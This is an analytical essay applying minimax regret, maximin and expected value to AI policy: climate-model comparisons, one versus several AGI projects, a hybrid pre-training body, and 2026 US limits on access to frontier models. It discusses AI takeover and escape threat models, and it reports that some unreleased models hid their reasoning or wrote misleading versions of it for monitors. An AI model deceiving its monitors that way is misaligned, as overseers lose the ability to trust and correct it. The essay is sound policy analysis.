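The gap in the table is the government's expected gain from learning the true state, so 0.583 is the probability at which that information is most valuable. It depends on the scores and is not evidence about how hard alignment is. If better auditing raised Mix to 50 in both states, for example, the implied probability would rise to 0.667. Adding or removing options can also change it, which helps explain why the rule's choices depend on which options are available.

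Analysts use this connection to compute minimax regret in problems too large to solve by hand. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2024) simulates a game in which a policymaker and Nature take turns, each making the best reply to the other's average play so far. The policymaker's reply is an ordinary expected-value calculation using Bayes' rule. One test had 300 observations on each of two treatments and more than 10^13,000 possible rules to mix. The program matched the known answer to five decimal places in 51 minutes.

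### Wald's result on admissible rules

Abraham Wald, the statistician who studied maximin, proved a much more general version of this link in the 1940s. A choice is admissible if no other available choice dominates it. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) covers problems with finitely many possibilities, like the main example. If such a problem allows lotteries, every admissible choice has the highest expected value under some set of probabilities for the states. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes the general theorem, which requires further conditions.

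A graph helps show why. Each policy is a point, with its score if alignment is hard on the horizontal axis and its score in the other state on the vertical axis. Lotteries between the policies fill the area between the points. An admissible choice has nothing above it and to its right, so it lies on the upper-right edge of the area, where a straight line can touch the area without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the probabilities at which the choice maximises expected value. Going from Mix to Centralise gains 25 points horizontally and loses 35 vertically, so the two states must have weights in the ratio 35 to 25, and p is 35/60, or 0.583.

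The weak compromise lies inside this area, so minimax regret can pick it only if lotteries are ruled out.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that people who follow Wald's approach always choose as if they were maximising expected value, even when they use his worst-case rule and even though their preferences may not fit any single set of probabilities. An observer who saw only one decision could not distinguish them from people who actually maximise expected value.

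Over several decisions, departing from expected value can lower the total score substantially. Suppose the government has a second budget to divide. Testing AI systems for hidden goals would add 10 points if alignment is hard, and auditing the people who control the systems would add 30 if a power grab is the main danger. If the government applies minimax regret to this budget alone, it spends a quarter on testing and three-quarters on audits, which implies that p is 0.75. Together with the earlier mixture of Mix and Centralise, this gives a total score of 51.7 if alignment is hard and 61.7 if a power grab is the main danger.

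If the government moved a tenth of the first choice from Mix to Centralise, and a fifth of the second budget from testing to audits, the totals would rise to 52.2 and 64.2. Both states would improve, so the two separate minimax-regret decisions produced a dominated package. Using one value of p for both decisions would have prevented this, provided it wasn't 0 or 1. Applying minimax regret to both decisions at once would also have prevented it, but different departments often make such choices years apart.

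### Evidence from climate policy

Economists have compared minimax regret with averaging in climate policy, where they can choose among dozens of competing models. Climate modellers often combine these models into one projection, partly because averages have matched past data better than the typical single model. Manski replies that this is partly a mathematical result, because for common measures of error, the error of an averaged prediction can't exceed the average error of the individual predictions, however good or bad the models are. In 2021 he, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio used minimax regret instead of averaging, treating each credible model as possibly correct.

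In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they found the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were true. They then scored every path in every model. A path's regret in a model was how far it fell short of the path designed for that model.

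The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and then quickly starts removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidate paths reach net zero later. Under the path with the smallest maximum regret, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and doesn't exceed 2.6°C in any of them. Across all candidate paths and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

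Rennels and colleagues also designed a path to maximise average welfare, with equal weight on every model. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path, and they attribute the difference to caring about regret. Their own results complicate that conclusion, because the candidate they found with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, like the minimax-regret path. A path's average regret is the average of the best achievable welfare in each model, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average welfare. The candidate with the lowest average regret therefore also has the highest average welfare.

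When both methods are limited to the same 100 candidate paths, expected value with equal weights agrees closely with minimax regret until 2050. After that, the expected-value path starts removing carbon dioxide several decades later than the minimax-regret path. The thirty-year gap appears only when the expected-value path can be any path and the minimax-regret path must come from a list. Rennels and colleagues didn't search all possible paths for the minimax-regret path, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if they had.

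In the study, regret favours fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon causes four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. In the study's model of this kind, warming eventually made cold countries such as Mongolia and Iceland thousands of times richer than they would have been without it, so the researchers capped the gains at 500%. Because minimax regret is determined by the highest regrets, its result depends most on this part of the study, which also needed the most manual correction.

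When a climate planner decides how fast to cut emissions, the serious mistakes are mostly on one side. AI policy has no comparable asymmetry. A government choosing between Centralise and Disperse could make a catastrophic mistake in either direction, and in the main example the largest regret is 50 for both options. Rennels and colleagues could also measure every outcome by its effect on people's consumption, but that measure would miss most of what is bad about a permanent dictatorship.

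The models are also far more developed. The best-known one, DICE, dates from 1992. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes how researchers found errors in the climate part of its 2016 version by comparing it with detailed global climate models. But economists still dispute the damage from warming, one of the two inputs that most affected the regrets. Without checks like the comparison with climate models, a set of 100 AI models would be much easier to bias, because a modeller could add one extreme case without contradicting any data.

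### Protection against a crude model

An expected-value maximiser might still use a robust rule because they don't trust their own calculations. Analysts don't have time to build a model that includes everything they know, so they build a rough one, and the option that looks best in it is often one whose value it overestimates. This is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a method fits the noise in its data too closely and then predicts badly.

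Suppose the advisers' full evidence would support a p of 0.5, but their rough model is equally likely to produce 0.2 or 0.8. If they maximise expected value using the model's figure, they choose Disperse at 0.2 and expect 52 points, or choose Centralise at 0.8 and expect 58. Either choice has an expected value of 40 points at a p of 0.5. Minimax regret does not use the model's estimate and selects Mix, which has an expected value of 45 points.

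A rule that ignores an estimate does badly when the estimate is good. If the full evidence supports 0.2, Disperse is worth 52, Mix 45 and Centralise 22. Advisers whose model gives either 0.2 or 0.8 would then do better by trusting it than by choosing Mix, if it gives 0.2 more than about 77% of the time. Ideal expected-value maximisers would allow for the model's errors and wouldn't need a separate rule. The defence of such a rule applies to people who know that their model is poor but can't say how poor.

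Some robust methods may protect against unforeseen failures better than others. Engineers design a lift to carry several times its expected load because the margin may cover failures they haven't thought of, and a policy that is good enough in nearly every simulated future has a similar margin. Minimax regret depends on the most extreme cases in the model, which are often the least reliable part of it.

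### Keeping the chance to learn

Robust rules often favour moderate policies, which may be easier to change later. If p is 0.7, Centralise has an expected score of 52 and Mix has 45. But suppose the government could never reverse Centralise, while it could switch from Mix to either other policy without losing points if it discovered the true state in time. Discovering the state would raise the expected score to 67. If the chance of discovering it in time is l, Mix is worth 45 + 22l, which is more than 52 when l is above about 32%. If switching late lowered the score by 5 points, l would have to be above about 41%.

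An analyst who maximised expected value but ignored the chance to learn would wrongly choose Centralise. Minimax regret would correctly choose Mix, but only by luck, because it uses only the scores in the table. If Mix were a treaty that bound the government for fifty years, its scores could be the same, and minimax regret would still choose it. Including the chance to learn in the calculation is safer than relying on a rule that happens to favour flexible options.

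A robust rule can slow learning. Che and colleagues study someone deciding between two hypotheses using evidence of unknown quality. Suppose the hypotheses are that alignment is hard and that it is manageable, each with a probability of 0.5, and one report says that alignment is hard. The source's accuracy could be anything from 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, to 100%. Someone who knew the accuracy would use it as their probability that alignment is hard. To minimise the largest possible squared gap between its own probability and that informed one, the government should settle on 0.75, as if the source were equally likely to be useless or perfect.

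With more reports, Nature's most damaging strategy becomes a mix of useless evidence and slightly informative evidence, with the latter getting weaker as the number of reports grows. To guard against this, the government has to treat a large body of evidence as weaker than it probably is. If the source is informative, the government still finds the truth eventually, but its error shrinks roughly in line with e^(−C√n), where n is the number of reports and C is a constant. The error of someone who knew the source's accuracy would shrink exponentially in n. Once n is large, the government needs four times as many reports to double the exponent, while the informed person needs only twice as many.

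That delay could matter a great deal if warnings about an AI system arrived only a few months before a decision. Most of the delay comes from not knowing how far to trust the source, so a government could shorten it by checking its safety tests in advance on systems with known faults.

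## Should advanced AI be built by one project or several?

The main example's choice between Centralise and Disperse simplifies a real dispute. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control.

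Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the West (here mostly the United States) merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. Only one project would then do pre-training, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

### What a merger would change

A single project with no Western rivals would have less reason to rush. The gain might be modest, however, because regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also gives companies reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research that improves their reputation, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

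A merger could ease or worsen competition with China. Pooling the West's computing power might give the US a longer lead, which it could use to pause when AI first becomes dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and might do so more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians would also find it hard to pause a project whose whole purpose was to beat China. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, so a merger could start such a race.

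It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government expertise, but it would also be a more valuable target and attract more serious attacks sooner. Forethought expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources to steal the technology and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

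A merger would more clearly concentrate power. It would remove rivals who could check the project's systems. It would also end the commercial pressure to sell the best AI widely and cheaply, so the gap between the project and everyone else would grow. The project would also be tied more closely to the government, because a president can give much closer attention to one project than to five.

### Why Forethought leans against it

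Forethought's most confident view is that nobody should be confident about the answer. Centralising AI development in one project could raise or lower the risk of an AI takeover, and could increase power concentration by a little or a lot. Forethought tentatively guesses that centralising would do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power is fairly certain and the benefits are less so. It expects China to speed up its own AI development in response, and it thinks the government could regulate several companies and help them protect their models.

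A single project could have checks on its power, such as limits on lobbying and a duty to let other companies sell its models, but Forethought has seen no plan for such checks that looks strong enough. Competing companies share their AI because they would otherwise lose customers, while a monopoly would share its AI only as a matter of policy, and its leaders could abandon that policy once they had enough power.

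Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong. Good security might be possible only in a single project, regulation of several projects might fail, or China might be unable to keep up. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. It hasn't modelled how the risks compare.

Some people think this debate is pointless because rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Forethought replies that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both survive. The government could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead. One method would be to make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

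Forethought concludes that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. But doing either well requires a competent government. A government that couldn't regulate five companies would probably struggle to run one project safely, so the failure of regulation is a weaker argument for merging than it first appears.

### The case for fewer projects

Critics of Forethought's analysis think it underrates the risk of theft. Thieves need to break into only one company to steal a powerful model, so several projects are only as secure as the weakest. In one critic's example, thieves have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. With three projects they have to divide their efforts, so their chance of robbing each one falls to 33%, but their chance of robbing at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To bring that back down to 50%, each project would have to cut its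 own risk to about 21%.

The figures are invented, and the 70% depends on the three attempts being independent. If all three companies followed the same government security standard, the attempts would be more likely to all succeed or all fail, and the 70% would fall. A fair comparison should also hold AI capability constant, since a merged project might build dangerous models sooner and have less time to prepare its defences.

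The same critic compares each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned AI systems. If each draw carries a 5% risk, five independent draws carry a 23% risk of at least one misaligned system. This is a strong reason for fewer projects if one hostile system could do more damage than several friendly ones could prevent. Rendall and colleagues add that when developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

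A defender of Forethought's position replied that one good project could also save the rest by finding a reliable way to align AI, or by producing evidence of danger that made every developer more careful. On this view, the world is safer with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it. The critic doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with their competitors. The projects are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because leading companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

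*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the critics on racing with an economic model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the chance of doom once AGI arrives goes up. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects to be worse off if it builds AGI. Consolidation can improve welfare in some conditions, but so can rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor, none of which requires a monopoly.

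The critics' most important objection concerns takeover risk, because people can't abuse control of an AI system that has escaped human control. Suppose a merger would prevent a fifth of AI takeovers, but would cause a power grab in 6% of the futures in which people stay in charge, where none would happen otherwise. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes 2 percentage points of it and adds 5.5 points of power-grab risk. By the break-even rule, the merger is then worthwhile only if a power grab is less than 0.36 times as bad as a takeover. If the takeover risk starts at 50%, the merger removes 10 points and adds 3.6, so it is worthwhile even if a power grab is up to about 2.8 times as bad. Forethought's low estimate of misalignment risk may therefore explain much of its opposition to a merger.

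Some critics also doubt that regulated competition is a real alternative. They argue that rules strict enough to stop a race would amount to centralisation, since one authority would decide who could train what. But an authority that approves training runs doesn't own the resulting models, and several companies would still have AI of similar strength. Some employees of AI companies support some public control over the pace. The policy institute IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

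### Could the project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme concentration of power. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose orders it follows when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious answer is the project's board. If the AGI then rapidly designed far more capable successors, the board would control systems that might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. Other countries would keep their independence only if the board allowed it.

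This depends on progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little outside help, and Forethought admits that it is speculating. Rival states might also threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, until the project shared its models.

A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over first. Forethought still considers the possibility a reason to prefer a government-led project. Company boards aren't designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive with AGI could ignore the board. A group of democracies would be safer than a single country, because the others could oppose a member that turned authoritarian. The arrangement should also be temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later, with more knowledge and better advice.

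Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft treaty based on these ideas. The nine founding members would include the US, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and would ban training frontier models outside the project. The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights or choosing the goals to train into a system, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to "kill switches" for the data centres.

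These safeguards are more concrete than a promise to behave well, but half the data centres would be in the US, and an American government with AGI might find a way to bypass the switches. If any founder could use its switch alone, it could also threaten a shutdown to get its way. The note tentatively calls an international project the best feasible option, while raising the concern that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's work contains arguments for both sides, partly because the 2024 analysis was about how many Western projects there should be and the 2026 notes were about who should govern one.

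### One body for pre-training, many companies for the rest

Another way to limit a central project is to give it less to do. Forethought suggests a hybrid in which one body does only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and sell access to them.

A more detailed version from an online discussion has more than five such companies. The central body couldn't sell services, lobby politicians or do anything else outside its task. Only this body could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western companies couldn't race one another at that stage. The companies would compete to sell the results, which would prevent the body from charging monopoly prices or reserving the benefits for its friends.

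*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a similar proposal, in which the US and its allies train a frontier model together and transfer it to licensed organisations in each country. Those organisations adapt the model and sell access to it. Competition law has a comparable tool called structural separation, which stops a company from owning several stages of a supply chain. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* gives the example of barring companies from related AI markets if they make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build.

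### The choice as a table

Two of the disputed claims can define the states in a decision table. One is that a single Western pre-training body would ease the race, including with China. The other is that the checks on that body would hold. Both claims are about what would happen if the body existed, so they are true or false whichever option the government chooses. Neither affects an arrangement without such a body, so the option of having several projects gets the same score in every state. All the scores are invented.

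| Option | Racing eases, checks hold | Racing eases, checks fail | Racing continues, checks hold | Racing continues, checks fail | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One project | 80 | 20 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Several projects | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Hybrid | 70 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

A single project is excellent if everything goes well but terrible if the checks fail. The hybrid scores 10 points lower in the best state because its companies still compete somewhat. It loses much less when the checks fail, assuming companies with strong models of their own could resist the central body.

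Maximin picks the several-project option, whose lowest score is 50. Minimax regret picks the hybrid, which never scores more than 10 points below the best option. Which option has the highest expected value depends on the odds. The next table treats the two claims as independent.

| Chance that racing eases | Chance that checks hold | One project | Several projects | Hybrid | Best option |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
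| 90% | 90% | 70.8 | 50 | 65.7 | One project |
| 60% | 90% | 61.0 | 50 | 60.1 | One project |
| 90% | 60% | 53.5 | 50 | 58.6 | Hybrid |
| 50% | 50% | 38.8 | 50 | 51.3 | Hybrid |
| 20% | 50% | 32.0 | 50 | 47.5 | Several projects |

An expected-value maximiser could therefore defend any of the three options, depending on how likely they think the two claims are. If both claims have the same probability, several projects are best when that probability is below about 46%, the hybrid is best from there to about 79%, and one project is best above that. The rules that ignore probabilities don't lead to any option that expected value couldn't also support.

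### What would change each answer

The expected-value case for one project depends mainly on whether the checks hold. If racing is 90% likely to ease, one project beats the hybrid only if the checks are at least 75% likely to hold. If the checks are 90% likely to hold, racing needs to be only about 54% likely to ease. Supporters of one project should therefore spend more effort showing how the checks would survive than predicting China's response.

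The assumption that the two claims are independent matters less. Suppose a competent government would achieve both good results and an incompetent one would achieve neither, so the claims are true or false together. One project would then beat the hybrid when the claims' shared probability is above 75%, instead of 79%.

Maximin's answer depends on the claim that several projects would be tolerably safe. If critics are right about theft and careless rivals, several projects might deserve 35 points instead of 50. Maximin would then switch to the hybrid, whose lowest score is 40. Officials who use maximin therefore have to decide whether several projects are safer than a hybrid whose checks have failed while the race continues, a difficult comparison that the rule doesn't help them make.

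Minimax regret is less sensitive to this dispute. It would still pick the hybrid if several projects scored 35, and would switch only if they scored more than 60. Its answer depends instead on the hybrid's own scores. If the hybrid is impossible, minimax regret picks several projects, because their largest regret is 30, compared with 40 for one project.

Adding the hybrid to the table doesn't change the regrets of the other two options, so it can't affect which of them ranks higher. The danger is that the government will choose the hybrid because of scores that the hybrid could never achieve.

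### Could the hybrid be built?

Companies already have the technical means to divide the work this way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained the model further on a large body of mostly computer code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The result scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) lists scores on the same test for two leading models of the time, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

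The same example suggests that controlling pre-training might not stop a race. According to a Cursor employee cited by The Decoder, only about a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model. If companies can add that much capability themselves, they could race in the later stages and neglect safety there. The hybrid's score in the best state might then fall from 70 to 50, in which case having several projects would dominate the hybrid.

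A government could forbid companies to do further pre-training, but it would also have to monitor reinforcement learning and other methods. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can identify companies scaling up pre-training by tracking the resources they use, but progress by other methods creates new problems. The government could limit the total computing power each company uses for any kind of training, but every extra limit would weaken the companies and make the hybrid more like a single project.

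Companies might also refuse to remain customers. Cursor has depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing programming tools, and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The hybrid would remove this conflict of interest by keeping the supplier out of its customers' markets, but it would also forbid customers to build their own replacement, so they would need a guarantee of equal treatment. *AI Neutrality* (2026) recommends requiring foundation model providers to be neutral when they serve other firms. Such a rule would be harder to enforce against the only supplier, since a mistreated company could not switch to another.

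The hybrid could also turn into a single project. In the detailed version, the central body may build AI agents that do AI research, and it has to share only models close to its best. During rapid progress, a small gap could soon grow large. If the body used that advantage to take control of the companies whenever the checks failed, the hybrid would score 20 and 10 in those states, the same as one project. Its largest regret would rise to 40, and minimax regret would pick several projects. At even odds on both claims, the hybrid's expected value is only 1.25 points higher than that of several projects, and a 9% chance of such a takeover when checks fail would erase that lead.

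Much therefore depends on the checks inside the central body. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes some for a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether one should exist. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project from training new models or giving AI systems wider permissions. Staff could trigger an emergency pause or raise objections anonymously through a representative. The project would also plan how to respond if its own members tried to seize power.

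Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American intelligence system set up in 1959 as one model for urgent warnings. Within a year, it cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. A fast warning would help against an AI system escaping control, but it would help much less against a power grab planned by the people who received the warning. For that danger, the board's independence and the companies' ability to resist matter more.

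The government could test parts of the hybrid before merging anything. It could require existing developers to separate pre-training from their other businesses and to supply outside companies on equal terms. This would show whether companies can compete well using other companies' models, and how much racing moves to the later stages of training. Because the developers would still have rivals, the test could not show whether a monopoly would keep sharing its models once it was strong enough to refuse.

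## Should access to the most capable models be restricted?

Somebody has to decide who may use advanced AI, however many projects build it. The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general sale. The software developer Simon Willison reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary.

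### The government takes over

The US government soon began making such decisions itself. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on the security of advanced AI. According to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for the most capable ones. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

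Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Within hours the company disabled both models for every customer, as Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

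On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this should not become the "long-term default". The administration allowed a broad launch in July.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that these steps together amount to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already said the order created an involuntary approval regime. In October, the administration still had not published its framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

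### The robustness test

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to judge such policies in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a "normal technology", meaning a tool that may matter as much as electricity but will change society over decades and remain under human control. They accept that they could be wrong. They distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe and think nobody can be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. They therefore argue that policymakers should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false.

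Their own proposals aim at resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They fall into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Fund research on risks, hire technical experts, require transparency from developers | Still useful |
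| Prepare for particular harms | Set up early warning systems, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Encourage open releases and competition, have several regulators instead of one | May make the AI harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the policies in the first three rows "no regret". The measures in the last row don't qualify, since they could do harm if superintelligence arrives, but Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend pursuing them cautiously and staying ready to change course. A government can change course on competition rules or the number of regulators, but it can't reverse an open release, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

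"No regret" policies have support well beyond people who think AI is a normal technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 policymakers and experts at the US Capitol, where there was strong agreement on steps that don't require confident predictions about when AGI will arrive. The resulting policy options included independent government testing of models and exercises that simulate a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor also found common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) supports independent audits, transparency from developers and a ban on unmonitored self-improvement by AI. The two outlooks still lead to different policies on access to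 models.

### The case against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies are hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need increasingly harsh measures.

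They also think that nonproliferation creates risks by concentrating the market in fewer competitors. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. The whole defence can also fail at a single point, such as a leak of the weights. When only a few companies have the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs.

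A less familiar argument is that central control can encourage dangerous designs. A developer who doesn't trust users might give the model more context to judge their intentions, such as their search histories, and more authority to decide for itself what is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this gives AI systems more of the autonomy and access that would make a superintelligence powerful.

Kapoor and Narayanan went further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before Trump signed the June order. They list three features of an "extraordinary" intervention, each of which means it needs more justification. Such an intervention acts on anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse, and relies on unilateral authority instead of the normal process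 of government. The June export controls probably have all three features, although the flaws that Mythos had found were real. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, similarly objects that the executive order rests on broad presidential discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons to explain why restrictions on AI are harder to enforce. Inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make and essential to a bomb. AI has no equally good point of control, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay access by only a few months, they argue, governments should urgently prepare for everyone to have the capability. Governments can prepare for AI-assisted hacking by finding and fixing flaws in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids.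 To guard against biological weapons, they can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

They admit that society didn't adapt smoothly to the internet in the days when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that restricting access may help in the short run. Resilience is also harder for a government to achieve than restriction. Congress would have to pass laws and find money, and many agencies would have to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. A government too disorganised to build resilience may therefore be tempted to restrict access instead.

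### The case for restriction

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises the "normal technology" essay and then asks what would follow if it were wrong. Many people in the field expect AI to improve itself, with each model building a better one. He cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Such an AI could quickly acquire dangerous abilities, and the first country to build it might gain a lasting advantage.

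Thompson accepts that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal. The argument for restriction is instead that new abilities can emerge without developers planning or even noticing them. Kapoor and Narayanan quote Thompson's view that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They object that Thompson leaves the restrictions vague.

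Slow adoption offers no protection here, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, although they stress it in their account of the economy. A criminal can use a new tool the same day, even if a hospital takes years to adopt it. A delay of a few months is therefore valuable if defenders use the time well, which was the aim of Project Glasswing. Such a limited restriction supports resilience instead of competing with it.

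Supporters of restriction also say that waiting for evidence could take too long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for starting with transparency laws and using what they reveal to write stricter ones later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this "dangerously naive" if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei forecasts, because governments are slow.

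By November 2026, people inside the leading companies were making a stronger case. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. This is evidence against assuming that AI will stay under control by default, but it is less useful for deciding whether outsiders or the companies themselves should have the models.

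### "No regret" is not minimax regret

"No regret" sounds like minimax regret, but the two can lead to different policies. In the example below, the government can choose only one of four options: build an early warning system, restrict access to the most capable models, promote wide access, or do nothing. The invented scores show how much better or worse each option is than doing nothing. The two states describe where the technology leads, and access policy doesn't affect which one occurs.

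| Course | If AI becomes superintelligent | If AI stays normal | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early warning | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Restriction | 30 | −10 | 25 |
| Wide access | −20 | 15 | 50 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Early warning is the only active course that passes the no-harm test, since restriction does harm if AI stays normal and wide access does harm if AI becomes superintelligent. But restriction is the choice that minimizes maximum regret. If AI becomes superintelligent, a government that chose early warning gains 3 points when it could have gained 30, a regret of 27. If AI stays normal, a government that chose restriction does 25 points worse than it would have with wide access. A policy can therefore be "no regret", in the sense that it never turns out worse than doing nothing, and still have a large regret in the technical sense.

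The no-harm test is closer to maximin, which also picks early warning from this table because its lowest score is higher than any other policy's lowest score. Neither depends on how much a policy could gain. Restriction would fail the no-harm test even if it gained 1,000 points in one state and lost a tenth of a point in the other.

Maximizing expected value gives a third answer, which depends on the chance of superintelligence. Restriction is best if that chance is above one in three, and wide access is best if it is below. At exactly one in three, both are worth 3.33 points and early warning is worth 3. Early warning, the only active course that passes the no-harm test, therefore never has the highest expected value. It resembles the weak compromise that E-admissibility rules out.

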